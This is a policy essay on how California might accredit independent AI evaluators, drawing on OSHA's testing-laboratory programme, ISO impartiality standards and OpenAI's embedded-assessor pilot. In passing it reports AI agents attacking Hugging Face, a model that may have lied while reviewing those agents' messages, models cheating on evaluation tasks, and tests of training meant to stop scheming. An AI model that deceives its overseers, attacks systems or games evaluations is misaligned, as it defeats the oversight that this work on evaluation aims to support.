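The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and recommends a different approach. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters reports that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that was no longer independent or expert enough. The report also recommends that California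 consider having officials assign auditors to developers.

None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom is about to leave office, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Becerra didn't mention licensing auditors in the statement CalMatters quotes.

The accreditor's decisions would matter more if testing were compulsory. A developer that buys a voluntary audit presumably wants to learn something or impress somebody, but once the law requires an audit, some developers will just want the cheapest and fastest one that counts. Suppose one licensed verifier needs 20 business days and another promises an answer in five. If both reports satisfy the law, a developer close to a launch will be tempted to choose the faster verifier, and the more careful one will lose business. This is the main objection to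 licensed private verifiers, and other industries offer evidence on how often the problem occurs.

Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on the report, has argued since 2019 for what she calls regulatory markets, in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must hire one of these regulators but may choose which. Competition is meant to push the regulators to find better and cheaper methods, and the government revokes the licence of any whose standards fall. Supporters add that private bodies can hire faster and pay more than a state agency.

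The government would find it hard to tell when a verifier is lax about catastrophic risks. Road deaths can be counted every year, but a verifier that is lax about biological weapons may look exactly like a strict one for a decade before the difference shows. The government therefore can't wait for outcomes and has to examine the verifier's work directly. If California could revoke licences but didn't inspect verifiers, it would rarely have grounds to revoke one.

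Assigning auditors addresses the cause of the problem, because a developer that can't choose its auditor can't reward a lenient one. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies, CalMatters reports.

Having the state assign auditors also has drawbacks. If an official sent a specialist in biological risk to review a model's hacking ability, the report would be independent but worthless. The state would therefore need a reliable list of who can do which test, which a scope of accreditation provides. It would also have to decide who pays, how long an auditor stays with one developer, and how a new auditor can learn a complicated system in time to be useful.

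The report proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud-computing service, and not necessarily to supervising the auditors. A surcharge on auditing fees seems better spent on inspecting the auditors.

### How small the pool of experts is

Whichever body California used would recruit from a very small group, as the contributors to one report illustrate. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and a dozen others (2026), argues that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. One contributor works at Transluce, an evaluator. Another has since joined California's emergency services office, which the state consulted on the November recommendations. A third, Tino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

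None of these moves is improper, since a new field has few experts and good ones get job offers. But an accreditor's staff would know that the evaluators and developers they supervise are their most likely next employers. AB 1405's rules on changing jobs apply to auditors, and California would need similar rules, preferably with a waiting period, for the officials who supervise the auditors.

### What others propose

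In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* of September 2025, the British government planned to work first towards professional certification for individuals. It would bring together professional bodies and other interested groups to draft a code of ethics and describe the skills that AI assurance requires. It considered accrediting assurance firms harder at that stage, partly because the technical standards were immature.

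That order makes sense for competence, which is largely a quality of individuals, but it does less to ensure independence. A fully certified evaluator may still work for an organisation whose contract lets the developer block its conclusions, and only a check on the organisation would reveal this.

The EU's AI Office, which plans to score evaluators, is closer to California's model, in which a public agency decides for itself. Brundage and colleagues' oversight body resembles the commission that California's Legislature dropped. *Trust but Verify* notes that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53, so more states may soon want to help decide who counts as a qualified evaluator.

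A developer could face separate approved lists in California, New York, London and Brussels, and an evaluator with 30 employees could spend much of its year on applications. This complaint about fragmentation is fair, though it is also useful to companies that oppose all regulation. SB 813 partly addresses it by requiring the agency, as far as practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept reports prepared for substantially similar requirements.

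Mondaq suggests that audits under ISO/IEC 42001 might qualify after a gap analysis. The agency should be careful about accepting such an audit in place of a capability test, because this would avoid duplication only by omitting the test.

### Dividing the job

Accreditation bodies know how to assess laboratories, but only a state can compel evaluators to comply, and it doesn't know how to assess AI testing laboratories itself. The natural solution is to split the work, as governments often do in other fields. An accreditation body would examine the evaluator against ISO/IEC 17025 or 17020 and publish the scope of its accreditation. The state would treat accreditation as evidence of competence, add its own rules on independence, and keep the power to inspect, suspend and revoke. Developers could help write test methods but would have no vote on who passes.

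California could do this under its present laws. AB 1405 already requires auditors to list their accreditations, and SB 813 directs the agency to draw on existing standards. Accreditation shouldn't be compulsory at first, because no evaluator is known to hold it for frontier capability tests, and requiring it would leave the agency with nobody to designate. The agency could instead accept other proof of competence for a year or two while accreditation bodies develop a scheme.

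The split would also help small evaluators. An organisation that runs one test well could seek accreditation for that test alone, at a proportionate cost, without having to show that it can audit a whole company.

The arrangement still depends on the state using its powers, and the first evidence of whether it will is due by 1 May 2027, when the agency must publish its criteria. The criteria will show whether California will supervise IVOs, by requiring them to open their files, let officials watch an evaluation and hand over unredacted records on request, or merely list those that submit an application and an annual letter.

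## How OSHA recognizes private testing laboratories

California would choose private testers itself, as the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has done since 1988. Employers may use certain equipment only if a nationally recognized testing laboratory (NRTL) has tested and certified it, and OSHA decides which private laboratories qualify. The products range from fire extinguishers to coffee makers and power transformers, according to *Product Safety Laboratories* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The manufacturer is the laboratory's client, so OSHA has to manage the same conflict of interest as anyone who supervises AI evaluators.

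### What a laboratory has to show

eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, the online text of the regulation, sets four criteria:

1. The laboratory can test each kind of equipment it wants to certify, with suitable facilities, trained staff, written procedures, calibration and quality control.
2. It controls the use of its mark, inspects production at the factory and makes field checks for misuse of the mark.
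3. It is "completely independent" of the manufacturers and vendors of the equipment, and of the employers who must use tested equipment.
4. It has effective procedures for producing objective reports and for handling complaints and disputes fairly.

OSHA allows a "completely independent" laboratory to take manufacturers' money. *OSHA Correctly Denied ED&D's Incomplete NRTL Application* (2005), an audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, quotes a 1995 interpretation in which OSHA explained that the organisation that analyses the results and decides on certification must be financially independent of manufacturers, vendors and users. The audit also shows that OSHA asked one applicant whether any owner, officer or director held more than 2% of the stock of a company whose products it might certify. That question can reveal a shareholding but not a laboratory's fear of losing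 its largest client.

An organisation that only tests products doesn't qualify. OSHA told the same applicant that it also had to be capable of certifying them. METR and Apollo Research currently report their findings but don't certify models, so they would fail this requirement.

### From application to revocation

The applicant names the test standards it wants to use and the sites where it will work. A test standard specifies the safety requirements for a particular kind of equipment. A standards organisation usually writes it after consulting industry, users and government. If a laboratory wants to use some other document, the Assistant Secretary of Labor who heads OSHA must first judge that document adequate.

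OSHA shortened its review of applications in October 2019 (Federal Register, 2019). Under the earlier procedure, applicants had three chances just to get an application accepted for review, and some cases took years as a result. Staff now check that the application is complete and give the laboratory 30 days to supply anything missing. They then review the technical content and normally visit a new applicant, sometimes with outside experts. The laboratory has 90 days to correct any faults and prove that the corrections are in use. If staff still intend to recommend refusal, the laboratory can pay another fee to revise the application once more, or send it unchanged to the Assistant Secretary.

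OSHA next publishes a preliminary finding and allows at least 30 days for comments. Anyone can read the application and the staff recommendation and send evidence that the laboratory is unfit. If a comment raises serious doubt, OSHA may order a special review or hold a hearing. It then publishes its final decision, which can't be appealed within the Labor Department.

Recognition lasts five years and covers only the approved standards and sites. A laboratory must apply for an expansion to add a standard. OSHA assesses each laboratory annually, and the laboratory inspects the factories of the manufacturers it serves. After certifying a product, the laboratory lets the manufacturer apply the laboratory's registered mark. According to OSHA, the mark signifies that the laboratory tested the product and that the product complies with one or more of the relevant standards.

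Laboratories pay OSHA for applications and audits in advance, at rates meant to recover the full cost. If a laboratory hasn't paid for an audit 30 days after the due date, OSHA starts preparing a notice that it plans to revoke recognition.

A laboratory that applies for renewal on time keeps its recognition until OSHA decides, however long that takes. After its first renewal, it can renew every five years by certifying that it still complies. The annual assessments are then the main check on whether it does comply.

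OSHA may revoke recognition, in whole or in part, if a laboratory no longer substantially meets the requirements, doesn't do its testing properly or has materially misrepresented itself. OSHA must first give the laboratory a chance to rebut or correct the alleged problems. It then proposes revocation, which takes effect after 60 days unless the laboratory fixes the problem or asks for a hearing before an administrative law judge. OSHA has the burden of proof at the hearing, whereas the laboratory had it when applying for recognition. The laboratory keeps its recognition until the final decision, because the procedure has no emergency suspension.

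### How rivals entered the market

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) was one of two laboratories that OSHA grandfathered into the programme in 1988, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General. By December 2012, GAO counted 15 laboratories in the programme. Some customers still seem to think they need UL's approval in particular, which Eurofins' *NRTL Standards* page calls a common misconception. Eurofins is a competing laboratory with an interest in saying so, but it probably wouldn't address the belief if customers no longer held it.

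Having more laboratories gives manufacturers more choice, but it doesn't show that testing is cheaper or better. GAO and the inspector general examined how OSHA handled the laboratories, but neither set out to measure how competition affected prices or safety.

Newcomers could compete with UL partly because they could test to the same published standards, including ones UL had helped write. AI evaluators, however, mostly use methods they developed themselves. If a regulator accepted only METR's method for measuring long tasks, and METR kept the details private, recognising ten more evaluators would give developers little choice.

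### Where the programme broke down

In September 1992, UL sent OSHA a statement that it was independent, in preparation for its renewal. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that OSHA accepted this statement without checking it, and did the same for another laboratory, now called SGS U.S. Testing. OSHA later wrote a procedure for checking independence but didn't make it compulsory. Its inspectors didn't review SGS's independence when they visited in July 2000, but reported that they had acquired no information that would call it into question. The audit showed that OSHA had no good way of knowing whether either laboratory had improper ties to manufacturers, though it did not establish that either did.

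OSHA agreed to tighten the checks. It began revising its process in 2008 and delayed final decisions on renewals until the new rules were ready. GAO found that by June 2012, 13 renewals were waiting, 10 of them for five years or more. Laboratories complained that OSHA hadn't explained how much evidence it wanted. One had to gather information on minority investors, some of them abroad.

New applicants could wait a long time too. Educated Design and Development (ED&D), whose complaint led to the 2005 audit, applied in October 1996 while also making and selling electrical test equipment. OSHA visited three times. On the second visit it listed 20 failures to meet the requirements and 15 other findings, but it didn't close the application until May 2003. The assessor told ED&D that he had already spent a lot of time helping it, though his job was to evaluate, not train. He also had 11 other assessment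 reports to finish and no support staff. The inspector general concluded that OSHA was right to refuse ED&D but should have closed such an incomplete application earlier.

GAO compared the processing times for all 13 applications that OSHA approved between June 2007 and June 2012 with the times that OSHA officials considered desirable.

| Type of application | Number approved | Time taken | Desirable time |
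|---|---|---|---|
| New laboratory | 2 | 2.6 and 5 years | 12 to 18 months |
| Expansion of scope or sites | 10 | 1.2 to 3.2 years | 6 to 8 months |
| Renewal | 1 | 4.4 years | 3 to 4 months |

Much of this was waiting time. Staff actively worked on a new application for about two and a half months on average. In the three files GAO checked, applicants took up to 11 months to make revisions. Even allowing that long for revisions and another month for public comment, the faster of the two new laboratories probably waited more than a year for staff to work on its application.

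Four people ran the programme. They handled applications, complaints and questions from other agencies, and were responsible for auditing about 120 sites worldwide. To reduce the application backlog, OSHA reassigned a senior engineer from other work, which left less time for audits. Several laboratories confirmed that OSHA had audited them less often. OSHA took eight years to reject one renewal application. Since a laboratory normally keeps its recognition while it waits for a decision, this laboratory could have kept certifying products for years after its term ended.

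The programme's funding made its staff shortage harder to fix. OSHA earns fees by doing audits, so its income fell when staff had no time for them. For fiscal year 2012, it expected about $100,000 in fees against $870,000 in spending, and it was counting on higher fees to hire more people.

The recognition programme seems to have improved since then. OSHA told GAO that it had cut average processing time from more than 48 months to less than 12, and that the programme's director now reviews every recognition decision. Previously, the person who reviewed an application often made the final recommendation too. GAO accepted OSHA's figures and closed its recommendations. The 2019 fee schedule still assumed only five full-time staff.

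OSHA has occasionally removed a laboratory. ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (2/26)* (2008) reported that Applied Research Laboratories had lost its recognition, and GAO found that OSHA formally refused one renewal between 2007 and 2012. Such small numbers could mean that the laboratories were good or that OSHA did not check them closely.

### Which steps would work for AI

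Most of OSHA's entry procedure would also suit AI evaluators, which should have to prove their competence, receive a site visit and accept a written scope. Public comment would be especially useful in such a small field, because developers, rival evaluators and former employees may know things about an applicant that officials don't.

OSHA can also recognise new laboratories that have no record in the programme. It gave Curtis-Straus and NSF International conditional recognition before it had seen them put their procedures into practice. Each had to notify OSHA within 30 days of certifying its first products, so that OSHA could check the work. An AI regulator could recognise an evaluator for a single test on similar terms, then examine its first real evaluation.

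The site visit would need some changes because AI tests often run on rented computers or inside the developer's systems. METR, for example, now has staff working at Anthropic. An assessor who visited only the evaluator's own office might see little beyond written procedures. The evaluator's contract with the developer should let assessors watch the test and read its logs wherever it takes place. If the developer refuses, the regulator should leave that work out of the evaluator's scope.

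### Replacing the test standard

OSHA's practice of recognizing laboratories for named test standards is much harder to copy for AI evaluators. A standard for kettles can specify how to measure the current leaking to the casing and how much is too much. There is no equally settled method for measuring dangerous AI capabilities, and usually no agreed limit. For example, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. An OSHA-style standard would have to specify how to count those attempts before the test.

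An AI standard couldn't publish all the test questions, since developers might train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. A workable standard would instead set rules for the evaluator: how to write the tasks and keep them secret, which tools and how much computing power the model gets, how many attempts to run, how to treat cheating, and what uncertainty to report. Different evaluators could then use different secret tasks under the same rules, but someone would have to check whether their results agree before relying on them.

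A rule like OSHA's on changing standards could let AI evaluators replace tasks that had become too easy without applying for an expansion, which takes six to eight months even when OSHA meets its own target. Under OSHA's rule, a recognised laboratory may change a test method or pass mark if it notifies OSHA, certifies that the new version is at least as effective and supplies the data behind that conclusion. OSHA can reject the change if the new version isn't "substantially equivalent" in the safety it provides. AI evaluators would need to show that the new tasks measure the same ability, because otherwise they could quietly make a test easier.

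An AI regulator would also have to retire tests, probably far more often than OSHA does for equipment. OSHA's *Modification to the List of Appropriate NRTL Program Test Standards* (2023) records a decision to delete standards from the approved list and change several laboratories' scopes of recognition to match.

Until limits exist, an AI evaluator should report its measurements without certifying that the model is safe. A scheme for accrediting AI evaluators would therefore have to drop OSHA's requirement that every laboratory also certify products. GAO suggested separating testing from certification as one option for OSHA itself.

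### Replacing factory inspections and the mark

Factory inspections work because a kettle on the production line should be the same as the one tested in the laboratory. An AI developer, however, can retrain a model after the test, change its instructions, give it new tools or loosen a filter, and users may not notice. This has already been a problem with GPT-5.5, because the AI Security Institute could not properly test the model's final safeguards. Users would have learned little about the safeguards they got from a mark based on the institute's tests.

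To replace the factory inspection, the evaluator would first need to record exactly what it tested. The record could identify the model by a digital fingerprint computed from its weights, the numbers that training produces, and would also need to list the versions of the instructions, tools and safeguards around the model. The developer would have to report later changes, and the evaluator would need continuing access to repeat part of the test on the released model without warning.

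This would still be weaker than comparing two kettles. The fingerprint is useful only if someone the developer doesn't control can verify it on the live system, and it doesn't cover the filters around the model. Repeat tests could catch some other changes, but a model's answers vary between runs, so a small sample could easily miss a modest change in ability.

The regulator would also have to define which changes require a new test. Testing every minor update would put developers through repeated evaluations that might each take weeks. But if only a new model name triggered a test, a developer could add powerful tools to an old model and keep the old result. A sensible rule would probably require a new test after retraining, new tools or weaker safeguards, and exempt changes that a quick repeat test showed to be harmless.

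A permanent mark makes little sense under these conditions. The evaluator could instead publish a dated entry listing the tested version, test conditions, result and expiry date. A significant change to the model would make the entry expire early.

### Running the programme

A five-year term may suit approval of an evaluator's general procedures, but approval of an individual AI test should expire much sooner, perhaps after a year. The regulator should also be able to suspend approval of a single test immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. Under OSHA's procedure, a developer could release a model based on a discredited evaluator's report while the evaluator waited for its hearing.

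An annual fee would avoid the drop in income that OSHA suffered when it stopped doing audits. The $870,000 that OSHA expected to spend in 2012 comes to $58,000 per laboratory if divided equally among 15 laboratories. That is too low as a guide for AI, because the programme couldn't keep up with its work on that budget.

Money alone wouldn't solve the staffing problem, because OSHA struggled to hire senior engineers and an AI regulator would compete with developers for experts. Other American agencies get outside help. In 2012, for example, the Federal Communications Commission relied on a government accreditation programme and two private organisations to assess the laboratories that test radio equipment, but no accreditation became final until the commission agreed. GAO didn't evaluate whether this worked better than OSHA's approach. The commission's approach still looks like the better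 model for AI, since a small agency could use its few experts to check independence and investigate doubtful cases instead of reading every application from the start.

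## Judging whether an evaluator is impartial

Like an OSHA-recognized laboratory, an accredited AI evaluator could probably take money from the companies whose products it tests. The accreditor would then have to judge whether that money, or anything else those companies control, is likely to change what the evaluator reports. Nobody can observe such influence directly, so the accreditor would rely on contracts, accounts, staff declarations and draft reports.

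### What the standards require

ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, requires a laboratory to keep looking for risks to its impartiality, whether they come from its activities, its relationships or its staff's relationships. Common sources are ownership, finances, contracts and shared resources. When the laboratory finds a risk, it must be able to show how it eliminates or minimises that risk.

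Under ISO/IEC 17025, the assessor has to judge whether a laboratory's safeguards for impartiality are strong enough. The standard sets no maximum share of income from one client, doesn't forbid staff to own a client's shares and sets no waiting period before they take a job with a client. A laboratory could record a risk, write a weak safeguard beside it and call the risk minimised. The assessor would then have to explain why the safeguard is too weak, without a numerical limit in the standard to cite.

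ISO/IEC 17020, the inspection standard, is more specific about organisational ties. Its 2012 edition sorts inspection bodies into three types. A type A body is independent of the parties involved, and neither it nor its staff design, make, supply, own or maintain the kind of item they inspect. A type B body is a separate, identifiable part of a larger organisation and inspects only for that organisation. A type C body has some role in designing, making or using such items but may sell inspections to outsiders if it keeps the two kinds of work separate. ISO and IEC have been working on a new edition, so an applicant should check which text its accreditor applies.

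A developer's own red team could at best be type B. A consultancy that builds safeguards for developers and also inspects them would probably be type C. METR and Apollo Research look like type A, but that status is weaker evidence of impartiality than it seems, because a type A body may still be paid by the owner of whatever it inspects. An evaluator that got 90% of its income from OpenAI could qualify as type A for inspecting OpenAI's safeguards if the assessor accepted its precautions against financial pressure.

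The assessor would also have to decide when an evaluator's research becomes design. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), Apollo and OpenAI had earlier worked together to stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Finding faults in a training method is ordinary inspection work, but an evaluator that also proposed the fix and later judged whether it worked would be inspecting its own design.

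ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, adds an outside check. The certifier must have a mechanism for safeguarding impartiality, usually a committee, in which the significantly interested parties have balanced representation and no single interest dominates. The committee must have access to the information it needs, and if the certifier's management ignores its advice, it may act independently, for instance by telling the accreditation body. The accreditation body has to judge who counts as an interested party and whether the balance is real. For frontier AI, a committee of three developers, a cloud company and one consumer advocate would represent several interests on paper, but the developers would usually outvote the others.

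ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't require such a committee, but an evaluator that only reports measurements would do well to have one anyway, because it would give someone outside the evaluator the right to see its contracts with developers.

### Credits, access and the next invitation

Fees are the most obvious way for a developer to influence an evaluator, and SB 813 already bans fees that depend on the results. A developer can also gain influence less obviously, by providing free computing. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read more than 70,000 messages that about 1,200 agents had exchanged. That model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, and the investigators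 could not rule out that it had "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture".

OpenAI therefore supplied the evidence, the main tool for reading it and the money to run the tool. An accreditor would want to know whether the investigators could have checked a sample with another company's model, and who would have paid if OpenAI had stopped providing credits halfway through.

The investigators also needed OpenAI's permission to keep working. The team of two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit at first had only two days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The extra time presumably improved the report, but it also made them dependent on the company's goodwill while they were still gathering evidence against it.

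The case is evidence that a careful evaluator can become dependent on a developer within days, but it doesn't prove that the findings were soft. The investigators were blunt about their own weaknesses, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because they had relied so heavily on AI to do the reading.

The longer-term pressure on evaluators comes from wanting to be invited back. Rif Saurous's testimony about "soft pressure" is fairly strong evidence that it exists, since it doesn't make METR, his employer, look good. The part of his testimony that CalMatters quotes gives no example of a finding changed because of it. Bauer-Kahan, who heard much the same from other evaluators, asked, "So what are you avoiding saying" to keep the access and contracts?

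Better testing could make this dependence worse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, because they arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators would need the same access as an employee to find them. Apollo has an interest in saying so, but the argument seems right. An evaluator that only needs a public login can publish what it likes and buy another login if it loses the first, but it can get unreleased models, training records and interviews with engineers only from the company it is assessing.

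An evaluator's staff can have their own conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many qualified people come from AI companies and may still hold shares they can't sell for some years. Others may later want a job at a company they have assessed.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements to admit staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September.

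The assessors get much less under the published terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes these terms most fully and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models.

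Some of the terms protect Transluce. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing and provides the devices and workspace. It will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to that committee. An accreditor should value the list of refusals highly, because it lets others check a negotiation that would otherwise be private.

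Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, and the restrictions on their conversations have drawn the most criticism. They may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Apollo's terms at length. Under these terms, Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

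If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cancelled a safety test to meet a deadline, the rule reasonably stops Apollo from publishing a rumour. But to get the confirmation, Apollo must tell OpenAI what it heard, and OpenAI may well be able to work out who said it. Zvi writes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Other employees will have noticed, whether or not the company was justified. All three have since criticised the programme. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise".

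Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI employees' internal Slack messages. Zvi is glad the programme exists but objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, described the access as "deep" and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

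The reply about standards is only partly convincing. No official standard exists, but two months earlier the evaluators had published the conditions they wanted. The reply about gradual deepening is more plausible, since both sides are new to this and a company has good reasons to protect unreleased models. But gradual deepening also means that Transluce and METR may have to judge OpenAI in their first reports while negotiating with it for more access. Transluce expects a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the details are still open, and METR's second assessment depends on agreeing its scope with OpenAI.

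ITPro reports that OpenAI calls its own researchers the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, so Goodfire will help debug the models as well as assess them. This looks mostly like what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. An accreditor could approve Goodfire as a skilled contractor and still refuse to treat its conclusions about OpenAI's safety as independent.

### The rules evaluators propose for themselves

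The independence section of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, bars the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular conflicts, such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist has many gaps. The employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at the same time, so it would miss someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He cites METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock-market listing, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic,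 yet the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

He also notes that AEF-1 bars control by the company under test but doesn't expressly bar control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. The announcements don't establish whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose a current stake. But a rival's investment could bias a report against the company under test as easily as that company's own investment could bias it in its favor.

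These criticisms are mostly right, although AEF-1's general duty to disclose could cover recent jobs and pending offers, and METR itself disclosed the job talks, in statements that Bak-Coleman links to. But a general duty is harder to enforce than a specific question, because an assessor can show that an evaluator answered a question falsely but may struggle to show that it should have thought of a conflict nobody asked about.

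The Forum's letter of 18 September asks for more than editorial control and a ban on payment tied to findings. More than 200 people had signed it by October, Jefferson Public Radio reported. The signatories ask developers not to own or govern embedded evaluators, or have other significant business with them. They want developers to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. They also want evaluators to have the same access as a senior employee doing comparable work, and to be able to speak directly to the company's board. Finally, they ask for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

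The Transluce pilot meets some of these conditions. Transluce takes no payment, controls the text of its report and can reach a board committee. The pilot falls short on access, and its redaction clause is looser than the letter's. The AI Evaluator Forum would let a developer redact only for a limited time, to protect critical interests such as security, customers' data and intellectual property. Transluce's terms use the phrase "other non-public information", which could describe almost anything an embedded evaluator finds. The published terms also include no promise against retaliation.

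Evaluators wrote most of these rules for themselves, and Conrad Stosz, who chairs the Forum, is head of governance at Transluce. Some of the rules, such as guaranteed funding, would benefit evaluators. The rules are still the best starting point for an accreditor, provided someone other than the evaluators decides whether each evaluator complies.

### A worked risk analysis

Calder, a hypothetical nonprofit evaluator, has 30 employees and an annual income of $6 million. One developer provides $2.7 million of that income, or 45%, and also supplies free credits. Four of Calder's employees hold shares in that developer from earlier jobs there. The contract lets the developer review every report before publication and remove confidential information, but doesn't define "confidential". Calder once helped the developer design a filter for biology questions. It now wants accreditation to test the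 developer's models and inspect its safeguards.

| Source of the risk | Possible effect on a report | Safeguard | Evidence to ask for | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of income from one developer | Managers play down a finding that could cost them the contract | Reserves to survive a year without the developer; a fixed term that it can't cut short over a finding | Accounts, bank statements, the contract, plans for replacing the income | The developer can still decline to renew |
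| Four employees' shares | They gain from a mild report, or from a harsh one about a rival | Keep all four off work on the developer and its rivals; sell the shares when the rules allow | Signed declarations, share statements, staffing records, access logs | They still talk to colleagues at lunch |
| Review before publication | The developer removes or delays bad news | A short list of permitted reasons, a deadline and a right to disclose every removal | The contract, each draft, the developer's comments and Calder's replies | Authors may soften the draft before the developer sees it |
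| Free credits and controlled access | Calder drops expensive tests, or tests only what the developer makes easy | Agree the budget and access before testing; publish refusals | The original test plan, request log and usage records | The developer still runs the systems |
| Jobs at the developer | An author avoids offending a future employer | No job talks during the work or for a year afterwards | Declarations and a list of where former staff went | Nobody records a friendly hint |
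| Earlier work on the filter | Calder overlooks faults in its own design | Another evaluator tests the filter | Old contracts, invoices and design notes | Calder may assume that the filter works when it tests the rest |

If the developer left, Calder would lose $2.7 million a year in income but might save $900,000 in costs that arise only from that contract, leaving a gap of $1.8 million a year. Its $600,000 in reserves would cover that gap for four months, and its managers would know this whenever they read a draft. Calder would need $1.8 million in reserves to cover a full year.

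To meet a 25% cap on income from one client, Calder would have to either raise its income from everyone else from $3.3 million to $8.1 million, or cut the developer's contract to $1.1 million and dismiss some staff. A strict cap from the first day would probably keep small evaluators out and leave the market to large consultancies. A limit that falls over three years, with a reserve requirement from the start, seems more sensible. Replacing the one developer with four others would also help, though Calder would still depend on the industry as a whole.

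The shares are worth less, but they create an awkward problem. An employee who holds shares in a developer shouldn't assess that developer, or a rival whose setbacks would raise the value of the shares. Because there are only a few frontier developers, this rule excludes the four employees from most of Calder's work until they can sell. If one of them is Calder's only specialist in biological weapons, Calder has to hire another or give up that test. An assessor should check that the evaluator still has eligible staff for every test it is accredited to run.

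The review clause is the one that should stop Calder from getting accreditation. A developer has a legitimate reason to check a report for stolen passwords, customers' data or details that would help an attacker. But under this contract the developer can call any finding confidential, and no reserve or declaration by Calder would reduce that power. Disclosing the clause, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, wouldn't be enough for accreditation, because readers still can't know what was left out of the report.

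Calder could fix this by negotiating a short list of reasons for redaction and a deadline of, say, ten business days, after which it may publish. It should also give the accreditor a confidential copy of the unredacted report. If Calder makes these changes, the filter is excluded from the scope, and the other safeguards are working, an accreditor could reasonably accept Calder on the condition that its dependence on one client falls each year.

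### When every document is in order

Suppose Calder makes all these changes and then tests the developer's safeguards against 40 attacks, of which 14 succeed. One draft of the summary reads, "The safeguards failed in more than a third of our attacks." Another reads, "The safeguards held in most of our attacks, with room for improvement." Both are accurate. Calder's director, who hopes to be invited back, chooses the second before the developer has seen either draft.

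The developer then reviews the report and asks for no changes. The author owns no shares, the reserves are adequate and the fee was fixed in advance. An assessor could read the whole file without finding a fault, and the director might sincerely believe that the milder sentence was fairer.

Some checks would make this harder. Before testing, Calder could decide to open the summary with the number of successful attacks and to call any safeguard inadequate if its failure rate exceeds a stated level. A colleague who doesn't know which developer is involved could write a second summary from the results. An assessor could compare Calder's reports across clients to see whether "room for improvement" appears mainly in those on the client that provides 45% of its revenue. With only a few reports a year and different tests in each, the comparison would often be inconclusive. It also wouldn't reveal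 tests that Calder never proposed because it expected embarrassing results.

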